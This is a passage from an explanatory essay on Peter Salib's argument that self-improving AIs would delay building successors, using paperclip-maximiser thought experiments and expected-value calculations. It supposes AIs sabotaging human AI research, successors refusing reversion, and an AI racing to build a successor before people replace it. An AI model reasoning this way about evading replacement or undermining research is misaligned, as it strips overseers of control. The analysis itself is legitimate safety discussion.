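Test scores may also be a poor guide to what an agent's successors will be like. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between an agent's performance on coding tests and its potential for further self-improvement.

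### Whether an AI would take the risk

Most accounts of self-improving AI assume that an AI will improve itself if it can. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual reason, which is that being smarter helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that:

1. A more capable AI with different goals would threaten the AI that made it, just as it would threaten people.
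2. An AI would find it about as hard as people do to give its successor the right goal.
3. It is easier to recognise this danger than to build a more capable AI, and easier to build one than to make it safe.
4. So an AI that can improve itself will probably see the danger before it knows how to avoid it.
5. It will therefore put off improving itself until it does.

The second step relies on evidence that training can produce a different goal from the one it rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips but came to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might come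 to value casting paperclips in moulds instead. The original couldn't easily copy its own goal into the successor, because nobody knows how to locate such a goal among a network's billions of parameters.

The agent might also be unable to try out a change to itself and then reverse it. A commenter in the forum discussion of Salib's argument points out that a successor with different goals would want to keep them, and so would refuse to turn back into the original.

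Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. He thinks they might resist an arms race better than people can, because there would be few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. People could still continue the research, though he suggests that the AIs might sabotage it. The coding agents that already edit their own code don't test his prediction, because researchers told them to do so.

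Part of the argument fails for an agent that cares only about its goal being achieved. In one of Salib's stories, a paperclip maker builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the paperclip maker's hardware. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist would not object if this led to more paperclips, so a successor is a threat to it only if the successor has a different goal. Salib accepts in a footnote that an AI with a perfectly aligned successor "might accept replacement gladly".

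Even then, the machine might take the risk. Suppose it can make 1 million paperclips as it is. A successor would make 100 million if it had the same goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it has the same goal is above 1%. If the chance is 50%, building it now yields 50 million paperclips on average.

Salib's prediction of a delay could still be right. If the machine could raise the chance to 90% by first studying the problem, waiting would be worth 90 million. But if there is also a 50% chance that people will replace it while it waits with a newer model that won't make paperclips, waiting is worth only 45 million, so it should build the successor now. Salib himself expects people to stop running old models once they have better ones.

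An agent with a modest goal has more reason not to build a successor. If its only goal is to keep one room clean, and it already has a 99% chance of succeeding, a successor can raise that chance by at most one percentage point, so a 50% risk of losing the goal would be too high.

The argument is also stronger for an agent that wants to make the paperclips itself, because a separate successor would then be a rival even if it wanted paperclips too. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training rewards an AI for what it does itself. But if the AI makes all the paperclips in training, the reward fits "make paperclips" and "let there be paperclips" equally well, so it doesn't determine which goal the AI will learn.

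An agent whose goal was a short piece of code that counted paperclips could copy that code exactly into its successor, and would only have to worry about whether the successor reasoned well. An agent with a complicated goal learned from people would also have to find that goal in its own network before it could pass it on, so it would have more reason to wait before building a successor.
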